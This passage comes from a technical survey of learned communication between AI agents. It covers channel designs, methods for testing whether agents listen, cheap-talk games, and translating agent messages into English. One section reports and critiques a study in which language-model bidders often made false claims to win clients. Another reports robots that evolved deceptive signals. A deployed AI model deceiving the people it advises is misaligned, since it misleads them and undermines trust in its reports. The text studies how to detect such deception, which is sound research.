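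In the riddle with three prisoners, both methods reached the best possible score within 5,000 games and did much better than agents without a switch. With four prisoners, RIAL did not beat the agents without a switch when each agent had its own network. DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network (parameter sharing). Sharing makes it easier to develop a common code, because any change to how one agent sends or reads messages applies to all of them.

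### Averaging the messages and learning when to speak

With many agents, a designer also has to decide how to combine their messages. In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced, each agent sends the internal state of its network, a list of numbers h. Agent j receives the average of the others' lists,

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hᵢ,

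where J is the number of agents and the sum leaves out j itself. Averaging works for any number of agents, but the receiver cannot tell who sent what.

In one test, the researchers drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers. After reinforcement learning, CommNet agents covered 94 percent of the levers, compared with 59 percent for silent agents. But pulling levers at random would cover 67 percent on average, so the silent agents had evidently learned badly, and the comparison overstates the value of communication.

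The other main test was the traffic junction, which became a common benchmark. Cars followed set routes and chose at each step whether to drive or brake, and a run failed if any two collided. Each car could see only the cells around it. With the best type of network, messages reduced the failure rate from 9.4 to 1.6 percent. On a larger map with four connected junctions, the rate fell only from 26.9 to 22.5 percent.

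IC3Net adds a choice of when to speak. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave each agent a gate gᵢ, which is 1 if it sends its state and 0 if it stays silent:

cⱼ = (C/(J − 1)) Σ gᵢhᵢ.

The agents learn the weight matrix C. They learn the gate through REINFORCE, as they would a discrete symbol. Each agent also gets its own reward instead of the team's average.

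The gate matters most when interests differ. In a hunting game with competing predators, the predators sent messages mainly before they reached the prey. The prey, trained alongside them, learned to stay silent. When the predators cooperated fully, their gates were open almost all the time, so Singh and colleagues fixed the gates open for the traffic junction task, in which each car could see only its own position.

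| Runs without a collision | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, shared reward | 30.2% | 3.4% | 47.0% |
| No messages, individual rewards | 29.8% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| CommNet: messages, shared reward | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| IC3Net: messages, individual rewards | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

IC3Net's gates were always open here, so choosing when to speak cannot explain its advantage over CommNet. Singh and colleagues credit the individual rewards, which make it easier for a car to learn which of its own actions caused a collision. On the hard map, individual rewards helped agents that could communicate but made silent agents perform worse.

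### Learning whom to address

An average gives every message the same weight, even if only one of them is relevant. TarMAC, by Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, lets the sender and receiver jointly determine the weights. A message has two parts, a signature kᵢ that describes whom it is for and a value vᵢ that holds the content. The receiver produces a query qⱼ that describes what it needs. The weights and the combined message are

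αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d), cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ,

where d is the length of a signature. If three messages have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, instead of a third each.

In one task, four agents searched a picture for assigned colors. When one agent crossed a blue patch, another that was looking for blue gave more weight to the first agent's messages and later reached the patch. In the hardest version, success rose from 69.1 percent without messages to 82.4 percent with averaged messages and 85.8 percent with TarMAC, so most of the benefit came from having a channel at all. On the hard traffic map, cars succeeded 74.1 percent of the time without messages, 78.9 percent with CommNet and 84.6 percent with TarMAC. A second round of messages before each action raised TarMAC's rate to 97.1 percent. Longer messages helped less, and messages of one number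 worked almost as well as messages of 64 numbers.

Without communicating, Das and colleagues' cars succeeded 74.1 percent of the time on the "hard" map, while Singh and colleagues' cars succeeded at most 47.0 percent of the time. The difference arose largely because Das and colleagues' cars could see neighboring cells. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking the designs.

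### Channels that are narrow, late or unreliable

RIAL, DIAL, CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC date from 2016 to 2018, and their main experiments assume that messages arrive intact and on time. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 drop that assumption. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes limited bandwidth from lossy communication, which includes interference, delay and lost messages. It notes that most earlier research on constrained channels focused on bandwidth.

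An agent that sends IC3Net's 128 numbers at 32 bits each transmits 4,096 bits per step. TarMAC's success with single numbers suggests that agents can often manage with far less. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reports that agents at a traffic junction succeeded about 30 percent of the time without communicating and 97 percent with an unlimited channel. Short messages through a limited channel also helped greatly. Agents that learned to choose the message size did better on average than agents with random sizes, but their results varied widely between runs. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents should encode messages for a narrow channel, while *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) separates learning to communicate from learning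 to act.

An accurate message can become misleading if it arrives late. If a car moves one cell per step, a report of its position that arrives three steps late can be wrong by three cells. Earlier methods stored messages in a buffer or learned when a message was worth sending. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) weighs what a message contributes against the harm caused by its delay.

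Lost messages are a particular problem for agents with gates, because a receiver may not know whether the sender chose to stay silent. Suppose a car sends a message in half of all steps and the channel loses 20 percent of them. The receiver then gets nothing in 60 percent of steps, and one in six of those silences is a lost message. If silence means "no danger", a designer should probably have the car send an explicit signal for it.

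*When to Communicate* (2026) objects that IC3Net's gate is a black box, because reward alone shapes it. It bases the decision on how far agents' beliefs differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

If one car puts the probability of a blocked junction at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.5, the divergence of the first belief from the second is 0.53 bits. If both put it at 0.9, the divergence is zero and a message about the junction would be redundant. Using divergence makes the gate's decisions easier to explain, but a sender that cannot see its teammate's beliefs has to estimate them. The agents may also disagree strongly about something that affects neither agent's action.

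### Signaling without listening

A higher reward doesn't show what the agents do with their messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if its behavior changes with the messages it receives. One might expect positive signaling by one agent to require positive listening by another, since an agent seems to have no reason to send informative messages to one that ignores them.

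Lowe and colleagues found that this is wrong for neural agents. Two agents with partly shared interests played one-round games, with new random payoffs each time. Both saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured "speaker consistency", the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It averaged 0.202 in games with two actions per player, compared with about 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

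The researchers then trained new agents, each of which received a random symbol in place of the other's message. Speaker consistency was 0.198, almost the same as before, although the messages could not have influenced the other agent. The average reward was also almost unchanged, at 1.42 compared with 1.43.

This happened because the same layers fed both the action output and the message output, so whatever separated situations by the best action also separated the messages. Even an untrained message output had a consistency of 0.171. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, because another network could predict an agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but shared layers are common, so a designer who finds that messages predict the sender's actions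 can't assume that other agents use the messages.

### Testing whether messages matter

The remedy is to change the messages and measure what follows. Three tests answer different questions:

1. Hold the receiver's situation fixed, try each message the sender might send, and compare the receiver's action probabilities. This measures listening.
2. Swap real messages between runs and let each run finish. A fall in reward shows that the trained agents depend on receiving the right messages.
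3. Train new agents from scratch with the same network but random incoming messages. If they earn as much as the originals, the information in the messages was not needed.

For the first test, Lowe and colleagues use the causal influence of communication, the mutual information between the message and the other agent's action *within* each situation. Suppose two messages are equally likely, and a car brakes with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The influence is then 0.53 bits. Pooling all the situations before computing the figure can hide it. If "I will turn left" makes the other car brake at half the junctions and drive on at the rest, the pooled data show no relationship, even though the car always listens. In the two-action games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89 percent of cases. (The published influence values have a minimum of ln M instead of zero,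 where M is the number of messages, so only the excess over that minimum measures influence.)

Replacing messages with zeros after training is less reliable. Networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so the reward may fall even if the messages carried no useful information. Swapping real messages avoids most of this problem. Retraining without a channel avoids it completely, and Lowe and colleagues recommend it for measuring the gain in reward. But Lazaridou and Baroni warn that the channel's extra network capacity might have helped the agents learn. Keeping that capacity and feeding the network random messages controls for this too.

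The one-step measure misses messages that affect behavior later. For longer tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages and following their effects over several steps.

### Rewarding influence and informative messages

The same measures can serve as training rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent k when its message changes what others do:

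reward = αe + βc, with c = Σⱼ D(p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)).

Here e is the ordinary reward, α and β are weights, mₖ is agent k's message, and aⱼ and sⱼ are another agent's action and situation. The second probability averages over the messages that k could have sent. In the braking example, either message earns 0.53 bits. This bonus gives the sender a reason to keep using a message before the message has improved the ordinary reward.

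They tested this in two games where each agent collects apples for its own reward, but all do better if they cooperate. For most of training, agents with the influence reward earned more in total than agents with the same channel but only the ordinary reward. In one game, the best results came from training the message output on influence alone, with α set to zero.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to the receiver to influence it, because the receiver learns only from its own ordinary reward and can ignore messages that don't help. This is plausible once the receiver has learned well, but early in training it may react to messages by accident, and a message that helps on average can still mislead in particular cases. Agents with conflicting interests may also gain from influencing others dishonestly. The method requires knowing how others would have reacted, either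 from access to their policies or from a network that learns to predict their actions.

Eccles and colleagues reward signaling directly in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their training loss favors a sender that uses a wide range of messages overall but is fairly predictable in any one situation. A sender that chooses between two messages by tossing a coin has 1 bit of entropy both overall and in each situation, so its messages carry no information. If it sends "1" with probability 0.9 in half of the situations and 0.1 in the others, it has 1 bit overall but only 0.47 bits in each situation, so its messages carry 0.53 bits. The loss pulls the entropy in each situation toward a chosen target instead of zero, so the sender can still experiment. Rewarding signaling alone could reproduce the failure that Lowe and colleagues found, so the designer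 still has to give the receiver a reason to listen and test whether it does.

### When a channel is not worth adding

Messages add little when agents can already see what they need. In the picture search on a small map with one color to find, silent agents succeeded 95.3 percent of the time and TarMAC agents 99.8 percent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that messages helped more in the traffic junction when the cars saw less. Agents may also coordinate through habit. When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, the agents settled on fixed actions and did not learn to communicate.

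Agents with a badly designed communication channel can do worse than agents with none. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020), IC3Net succeeded in 40.47 percent of runs on a hard traffic map, compared with 48.10 percent for cars that could not communicate and 89.24 percent for TarMAC. In a StarCraft task where ten units search for an enemy, CommNet won 9.2 percent of games, while silent agents won 18.0 percent with a shared reward and 35.4 percent with individual rewards. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tended to gather in one place and explore together, which is slower than searching separately.

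Before building a channel, a designer can train one controller that sees every agent's observations and chooses all their actions, then compare its reward with that of well-trained agents that don't communicate. The difference is roughly the most any channel could add, and the actual gain must also justify the channel's bandwidth and delay. This comparison is reliable only if the controller learns well. In one of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' traffic tests, a single network with access to everything failed in 34.8 percent of runs, compared with 19.5 percent for cars that could not communicate.

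## Checking whether learning agents tell the truth

Changing the messages and watching how the receiver responds shows whether agents use their channel, but not whether the messages are true. Teammates that share one reward have little reason to deceive each other, but a scout that earns more when the carrier overshoots may learn to mislead it.

### False, misleading and incomplete messages

A false message contradicts what the sender knows. To detect one, a tester compares its literal content with the sender's private information. The message must have an agreed meaning, so this test works for English sentences but not for newly invented symbols.

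A misleading message leads the receiver to a worse action, so the tester has to compare the receiver's payoff with a baseline, such as what it would earn by ignoring every message. Cai and Wang's receivers earned less than that baseline at the largest bias.

An incomplete message leaves out something the sender knows. Testers usually measure completeness by normalized mutual information, the mutual information between state and message divided by the entropy of the state. It is 1 if the message identifies the state and 0 if the sender is babbling, meaning that the message is independent of the state. For a biased sender, the tester can also compare the measured value with the value in the most informative equilibrium.

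Suppose the parcel is at 0.30 and the scout would like the carrier to stop at 0.40. The three properties can come apart:

| Scout's rule | How the carrier reads it | False? | Carrier's stop | Information left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the position | Subtracts 0.1 | Yes | 0.30 | None |
| Add 0.1 to the position | Literally | Yes | 0.40 | None |
| State the position | Subtracts 0.1 | No | 0.20 | None |
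| Name only the half of the road | Drives to the middle of that half | No | 0.25 | Most |

In the first row the message is false but harmless. In the third row the message is true, but the carrier ends up in the wrong place because it expects exaggeration. The baseline matters in the second row, where the carrier misses by 0.10 but without any message would stop at 0.50 and miss by 0.20.

### Negotiators with selfish and shared rewards

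The 2024 survey *Emergent Language* suggests that meaningful communication might emerge between cooperating agents but not in a fully competitive setting. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared selfish and cooperative agents in the same game. Two neural agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden value for each kind of item. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

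The agents had up to two channels. The first showed each proposal to the other agent, and a proposal was binding once the other agent accepted it. The second carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which did not commit the sender to anything. When the first channel was closed, an agent had to accept or reject a proposal it couldn't see.

Selfish agents, each rewarded only for its own items, achieved 77 percent of the highest possible joint payoff with no communication channel and 75 percent with symbols alone. They mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly alternated in claiming all the items. The middle half of their results with visible proposals alone lay between 81 and 95 percent, and they averaged 87 percent with both channels. They also learned to compromise, keeping the items they valued most and giving up others.

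Agents rewarded for the sum of both payoffs did use the symbols. They achieved 99 percent of the highest joint payoff with symbols alone, compared with 95 percent without a channel. The gain is small because these agents already had a good strategy that needed no communication, in which one of them takes every item it values at all.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cite Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That overstates the theorem, since informative intervals are still possible on the road at any bias below 1/4. The agents' failure to learn a code also doesn't prove that no informative equilibrium exists. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents' inability to remember earlier games mattered, because it kept them from punishing a partner whose words and proposals didn't match.

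The experiment also does not isolate the effect of binding offers. Visible proposals differ from the symbols in two ways, since they are binding and their numbers have a meaning from the start. A third channel, with numerical offers that the sender could later ignore, would separate the two effects.

### Two learners and a known bias

A negative result for selfish negotiators does not show what happens when interests conflict only in part. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues as an important exception to the mostly negative findings. Neural agents in that experiment played a version of the Crawford–Sobel game on a circle and communicated even when the sender had a bias. But nobody has worked out the game's equilibria, so it is hard to tell whether the agents revealed as much as theory allows.

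Condorelli and Furlan therefore used the straight road again. The parcel lay at one of six positions from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart, and the scout had six symbols. Each agent kept a table of estimated rewards, with one entry for every choice in every situation. After each round, it updated the entry it had used, closing a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the reward it received. It usually made the choice with the highest estimate and sometimes tried others, but the rate at which it did so fell toward zero. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 values of the bias between 0 and 0.5.

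At most biases, the agents settled on an almost exact equilibrium, usually within a million rounds. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and it was the second when the first was barely better for the sender. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

At smaller biases, the agents revealed less than they could have. With positions 0.2 apart, exact reporting remains an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the agents reported exactly only when the bias was nearly zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to a less informative equilibrium, the best one available when the bias is just above 0.1. A designer who sees vague messages from learning agents therefore can't assume that the conflict of interest makes them unavoidable. More exploration brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium, so longer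 training is worth trying before changing the incentives.

Unlike Cai and Wang's subjects, these agents did not overcommunicate.

### When play never settles

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies the same conflict with a receiver that adapts much faster. Only the scout learns by trial and error. The carrier knows the scout's current rule in every round and stops at the average position the message implies, allowing for the scout's occasional random messages.

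Calvano and colleagues prove that when the agents have common interests, any stable result must be highly informative. With 21 positions, it achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain over babbling, even if the scout starts by babbling. But in their main simulations, the scout never learned to reveal everything. Random messages make the carrier cautious, so it stops somewhat closer to the middle of the road than the position indicated by the message. Scouts far from the middle then gain by exaggerating outward, and positions near the ends come to share messages. When the scout reduced its exploration very slowly, it nearly always learned to reveal everything.

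They prove that learning never settles on any equilibrium when the bias is more than half the spacing between positions. For example, with a bias of 0.1 on a continuous road, the scout in the best equilibrium reports only whether the parcel lies beyond 0.3. A scout that sees the parcel at 0.40 would like the carrier to stop at 0.50, but its message brings the carrier to 0.65. If a spare message is sent only in random trials, it carries no information, so the carrier responds by stopping at 0.50. The scout therefore learns to send the spare message when it sees the parcel at 0.40, which breaks the equilibrium.

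Having no spare messages doesn't help. Suppose two messages both mean "beyond 0.3", and scouts at the far end of that stretch happen to use one of them slightly more. The carrier begins to stop further along when it hears that message, so more scouts from the far end use it, and the two messages gradually come to mean different things.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the scout kept one or more fixed messages for the top of the road. At each position below that, it gradually switched to messages used for higher positions, because it gained by making the position seem more distant. At those higher positions, it then switched to other messages. Messages no longer used at any position came to mean "no information", and the scout started using them again near the middle. Calvano and colleagues compare this pattern to an escalator. At any moment the messages below the cutoff nearly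 identified the position, and both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The instability has been proved, but the higher earnings have only been shown in simulations.

The two studies disagree directly at a bias of 0.2, where Condorelli and Furlan's agents settle and Calvano and colleagues' scout keeps cycling. Two assumptions probably account for this:

- **Exploration.** Condorelli and Furlan let it fade to zero. Once nobody sends a spare message, the carrier's response to it stops changing and need not tempt anyone. In the other model, random messages continue forever, so a spare message always leads to a stop near 0.50.
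- **The receiver's speed.** Condorelli and Furlan's carrier learns from its own rewards at the same rate as the scout. The other carrier adjusts at once, so it can follow a code that keeps changing.

Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results still hold if the carrier has to learn, provided that it learns faster than the scout in the long run. They conjecture that messages would be less informative if the carrier learned more slowly than the scout, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. A person who gets advice from a frequently updated program could easily be the slower learner.

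A changing code also complicates testing. If a message means 0.2 this week and 0.4 next week, a tester who pools both weeks will underestimate how much a receiver that keeps up with the change can learn from it. The tester should measure short periods separately and repeat the test after the sender has learned more.

### Selection for deception

In these models, a scout's messages become less informative because its interests differ from the carrier's. Competition can also favor signals that send others to the wrong place. In 2007, Dario Floreano and colleagues reported an experiment with robots that searched for food and could emit light. Signals that helped others find food evolved when the robots were genetically similar or when whole groups were selected together. When unrelated robots were selected individually, deceptive signals evolved and the groups found less food.

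Language-model agents can change their strategies by rewriting their own instructions, without successive generations or training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with two bidders competing for a client in 50 scenarios. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior developer needs 10 days but would charge $6,500. An honest bidder therefore has to admit that it fails one requirement. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the bidders' private profiles. On a sample of 50 sessions, the auditor agreed closely with two human experts about which statements were deceptive.

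The six bidding models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview. When instructed only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, with no mention of deception, they made at least one false claim in 84–94 percent of sessions. After each model revised its strategy, the range was 90–98 percent. Win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent.

Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Each agent revised its strategy only once, after a five-round session, and most of the lying was already present before the revision. The client also never learned the truth, so lying carried no later penalty.

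The published numbers raise further doubts. When each bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, yet for Qwen the study reports 88 percent of sessions and 52 percent of turns. In the same setting, no model's win rates as first and second bidder add up to more than 16 percent, although the client had to name a winner. The finding that bidders often lied without permission is more convincing than the finding that they won by learning to lie.

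The comparison with honest strategies is weaker still. Before revising their strategy, some agents received advice not to lie. Gemini then won every time, but it and Kimi averaged 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The results for their "honesty-guided" bidders therefore don't show how well a truthful bidder would do.

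### Eight language models as biased senders

The Crawford–Sobel game, unlike bidding, has a calculated limit on how much an agent should reveal. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the scout's role. The researchers gave each model the state and its own bias, and asked for one short message. They used three versions of the prompt. The neutral version included both agents' payoff formulas. The second instructed the model to maximize its payoff and described both agents' goals in words. The third stressed accuracy and honesty and gave only the model's own formula. A statistical decoder replaced the live receiver and learned to estimate the state from the model's other messages.

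The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The study made 39,569 calls, including those in later tests with hints. The averages below leave out Llama because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Normalized mutual information in the most informative equilibrium | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
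| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages were mostly bare numbers, typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A model that sees 0.30 with a bias of 0.12 would send about 0.42. The decoder learns to subtract the bias and recovers the state, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. A receiver that took 0.42 literally would choose the action the sender wants. No such receiver took part, so the experiment measures how much the messages reveal but not whether they would mislead anyone.

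The exaggerated numbers help reconcile this result with the bidders' lies. If a sender adds 0.12 to every state it reports, different states still produce different messages, so a receiver that knows the rule can still work out the true state. But if every developer promises delivery within 14 days, the client can no longer tell the fast ones from the slow ones.

### A decoder that hid the answer

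The researchers also tested whether the models could work out the most informative equilibrium when told how many intervals it has, but not where the boundaries lie. Their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. That worked for bare numbers. With this hint, however, some messages contained a label such as "Interval 7", and others contained a range such as 0.51 to 0.74. The decoder took 7 from the first and 0.51 from the second, and put both on the same scale.

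At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named an exact equilibrium interval in 80 percent of its messages, but the faulty decoder classified it as distinguishing only two intervals, with a normalized mutual information of 0.17. A corrected decoder, which treats ranges, single values and interval numbers separately, found six intervals and a normalized mutual information of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The correction reversed the conclusion about which models could produce the equilibrium.

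Hasani Balyani and colleagues confirmed the correction by extracting the interval from each message and checking it against the calculated one, which required no fitted decoder. A correct interval appeared in 20 to 99 percent of messages from the four newer reasoning models, depending on the model and bias, but almost never in messages from the other four models.

The high values for messages without a hint hold even without that correction, but only if the decoder can read the numbers in the messages. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's general meaning, could not recover the value from a message such as "0.0592", so nearly complete revelation looked like babbling. Before trusting a low information score, a tester should try the decoder on messages with known content and read some of the messages directly.

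The study is a preprint by a team of five, who found and corrected these errors themselves. They published their code and every message, so other researchers can check the figures. An independent test of the figures with live receivers would also be worthwhile.

### Honesty, habit or weak strategy

The models' openness has at least three possible explanations. They may value honesty, they may follow a habit from training, or they may not see how being vague could help them.

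Literal honesty explains the messages poorly, because an honest report of a state of 0.30 would be 0.30. Emphasizing honesty instead of payoff barely changed how much the models revealed. But the prompt never defined what a number in the message means, so a model that sends 0.42 may be recommending an action instead of claiming that the state is 0.42. In that case, the message isn't false. Asking the models for a full sentence about the state would settle this.

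Habit is a plausible explanation because every version of the prompt describes the sender's goal as the sum of the state and the bias, and a model may just add them and send the result. A tester could describe the goal without that sum, ask for words instead of numbers, or present the game as a conversation about delivery times. If the sender then reveals more or less while the incentives stay the same, habit is a more likely explanation than a stable preference for openness.

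Weak strategy cannot fully explain the reasoning models' behavior. They correctly answered 91 percent of simple questions about the two agents' favorite actions, and they could often name equilibrium intervals after a hint. They may have recalled the equilibrium formula rather than derived it, since it is well known and probably appeared in their training data. When the researchers suggested an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the hint with any regularity, naming a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 percent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 percent.

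Vagueness would also have increased the sender's expected loss in this experiment. At a bias of 0.04, a sender that reveals everything to the decoder has an expected loss of 0.0016, compared with 0.0148 for one that uses the equilibrium intervals. The decoder adapts to whatever rule the sender follows, so the sender is effectively committing to a rule in advance. In the road example, a sender that can commit does best by revealing everything. The prompt did not explain how the receiver would read the messages, so the models may have been open for some other reason.

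In a better test, the scout would earn less by being open. Suppose again that the parcel is at A with probability 0.3 and otherwise at B, and that the scout earns 1 whenever the carrier drives to A. If the carrier learns from the scout's past messages, a scout that always reveals the location earns 0.3 on average, while one that slants its reports as the prosecutor slanted his investigation can earn almost 0.6. The tester should explain to the model how the carrier learns and let it play the scout for many rounds with feedback. If the model understands the gain from slanting its reports and still reports truthfully, it gives up nearly half its possible payoff. That would be much stronger evidence of honesty than any result on the road.

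The same models should also play the bidding game, where a lie can win a contract. If they lie in it but reveal everything on the road, their openness on the road is weak evidence that they can be trusted as advisers.

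## Translating an invented protocol into human language

A person must know what an invented message means before checking whether it is true. An engineer who wants to know why two cars collided would likewise need to know what the cars told each other, which is hard to work out if they exchanged lists of numbers. Translators between human languages usually learn from texts that exist in both, but no such texts exist for the cars' code. It is also unclear what would make a translation of the code correct.

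### Matching beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein proposed in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. "Neuralese" is their word for the messages of neural agents. Suppose a car is equally likely to be in a junction, near it or far from it, and a second car cannot see the first. For each situation, the table shows how often the first car sends a learned message, "7", and how often human drivers would say each of three phrases.

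| Message | In the junction | Near it | Far away | Listener's belief that the speaker is in the junction | Divergence from "7" | Share of human messages in situations where the car sends "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | | |
| "crossing now" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.01 bits | 25% |
| "okay" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 bits | 60% |
| "not there yet" | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 1.72 bits | 15% |

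Bayes's rule turns each row into beliefs. A listener that hears "crossing now" puts the probability of the junction at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.75, and of each other situation at 0.125. The KL divergence of the beliefs after "7" from these is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.75) + 2 × 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.125) = 0.01 bits.

The best translation is "crossing now", the phrase with the smallest divergence. A translator that matched messages by frequency of use would choose "okay", because people say it most often in the situations where the car sends "7". But people say "okay" everywhere, so it carries no information about the speaker's location.

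In most games the listener also sees something, which affects what it concludes from a message. The full measure therefore averages the divergence over the listener's possible observations x:

q(z, z′) = E[D(β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x))],

where z is the agent's message, z′ the human phrase and β the listener's beliefs.

One could instead match messages by the actions they produce. Andreas and colleagues explain the difference with an example about shapes. The target is a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, and the listener pulls a lever marked "large" or "small". The agents have a word for each shape, while the human language has only "few sides" and "many sides". Translating the agents' word for the hexagon as "many sides" is accurate but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Translating it as "few sides" leads the listener to pull the right lever but also to believe that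 the target is a triangle. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

They also proved that this choice limits the loss in reward. In a game with one message and one action, with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener that acts on a translation gets on average at most √(2D) less reward than one that knows the speaker's code. D is the divergence measured with natural logarithms. The limit is 0.12 for "crossing now" but 0.96 for "okay", which is close to the largest possible loss of 1.

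### Learning from people in the same situations

Computing these beliefs requires knowing how often agents and people send each message in each situation. For the agents, this comes from their own policy. For people, Andreas and colleagues paid pairs of online workers to play 382 rounds of a driving game, in which each player steered a car through fog and could send the other messages of one to three words. They then fitted a model that predicts what people say in each situation. The people had to play the same game as the agents, but didn't have to play with them or translate anything.

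The researchers also used two referential games, with colors and with photographs of birds. In the test, a listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker had been in. The listener was a statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people's choices 77 to 83 percent of the time. *Translating Neuralese* reports these success rates, where guessing would give 50 percent:

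| Game | Translation by frequency | Translation by belief | Human messages, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 45% | 57% | 77% |

Belief matching clearly helped, but the driving messages remained hard to understand. A second driving test replayed recordings of human drivers and translated their messages into the agents' code. Belief matching gave the highest average reward, but the players completed 67 percent of games with either method and 64 percent with random translations, so completion depended very little on the translation. The recorded drivers also could not react to the agent's actions.

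A more direct approach is to show a trained sender captioned photographs and pair each message with the photograph's caption. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used 50,000 such pairs to train and score a translation model. This method requires access to the sender and a caption for every picture. A caption also describes what a person noticed, which may differ from what the message conveys. For example, if a symbol tracks brightness, the model will learn to translate it into whatever people tend to write about bright pictures.

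### Translating without paired examples

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into English without paired examples. They collected messages from a referential game with ten photographs, and separately collected English captions from the same image collection, without telling the system which caption belonged with which message. The system started from a model trained on English and learned through back-translation. It translated an English sentence into the agents' code and back, and was trained to recover the original sentence.

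The main score was BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. It ranged from 6.08 when the distractors came from the same broad group as the target, such as a cow beside a giraffe, to 9.21 when each distractor came from a different category. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Levy and colleagues find the results encouraging because the same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions. But 5.65 is a low standard, since the method translated a Chinese caption about two zebras as a sentence about a herd of elephants.

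A second measure, CLIP score, compares a translation with the picture. Human captions scored 0.29, the best translations 0.19 and translations from untrained agents 0.15, so the method closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and human captions. Some translations began correctly and then added things that were not in the picture. One translation for a picture of a table with a laptop added a computer mouse, perhaps because the system had learned how long a caption usually is.

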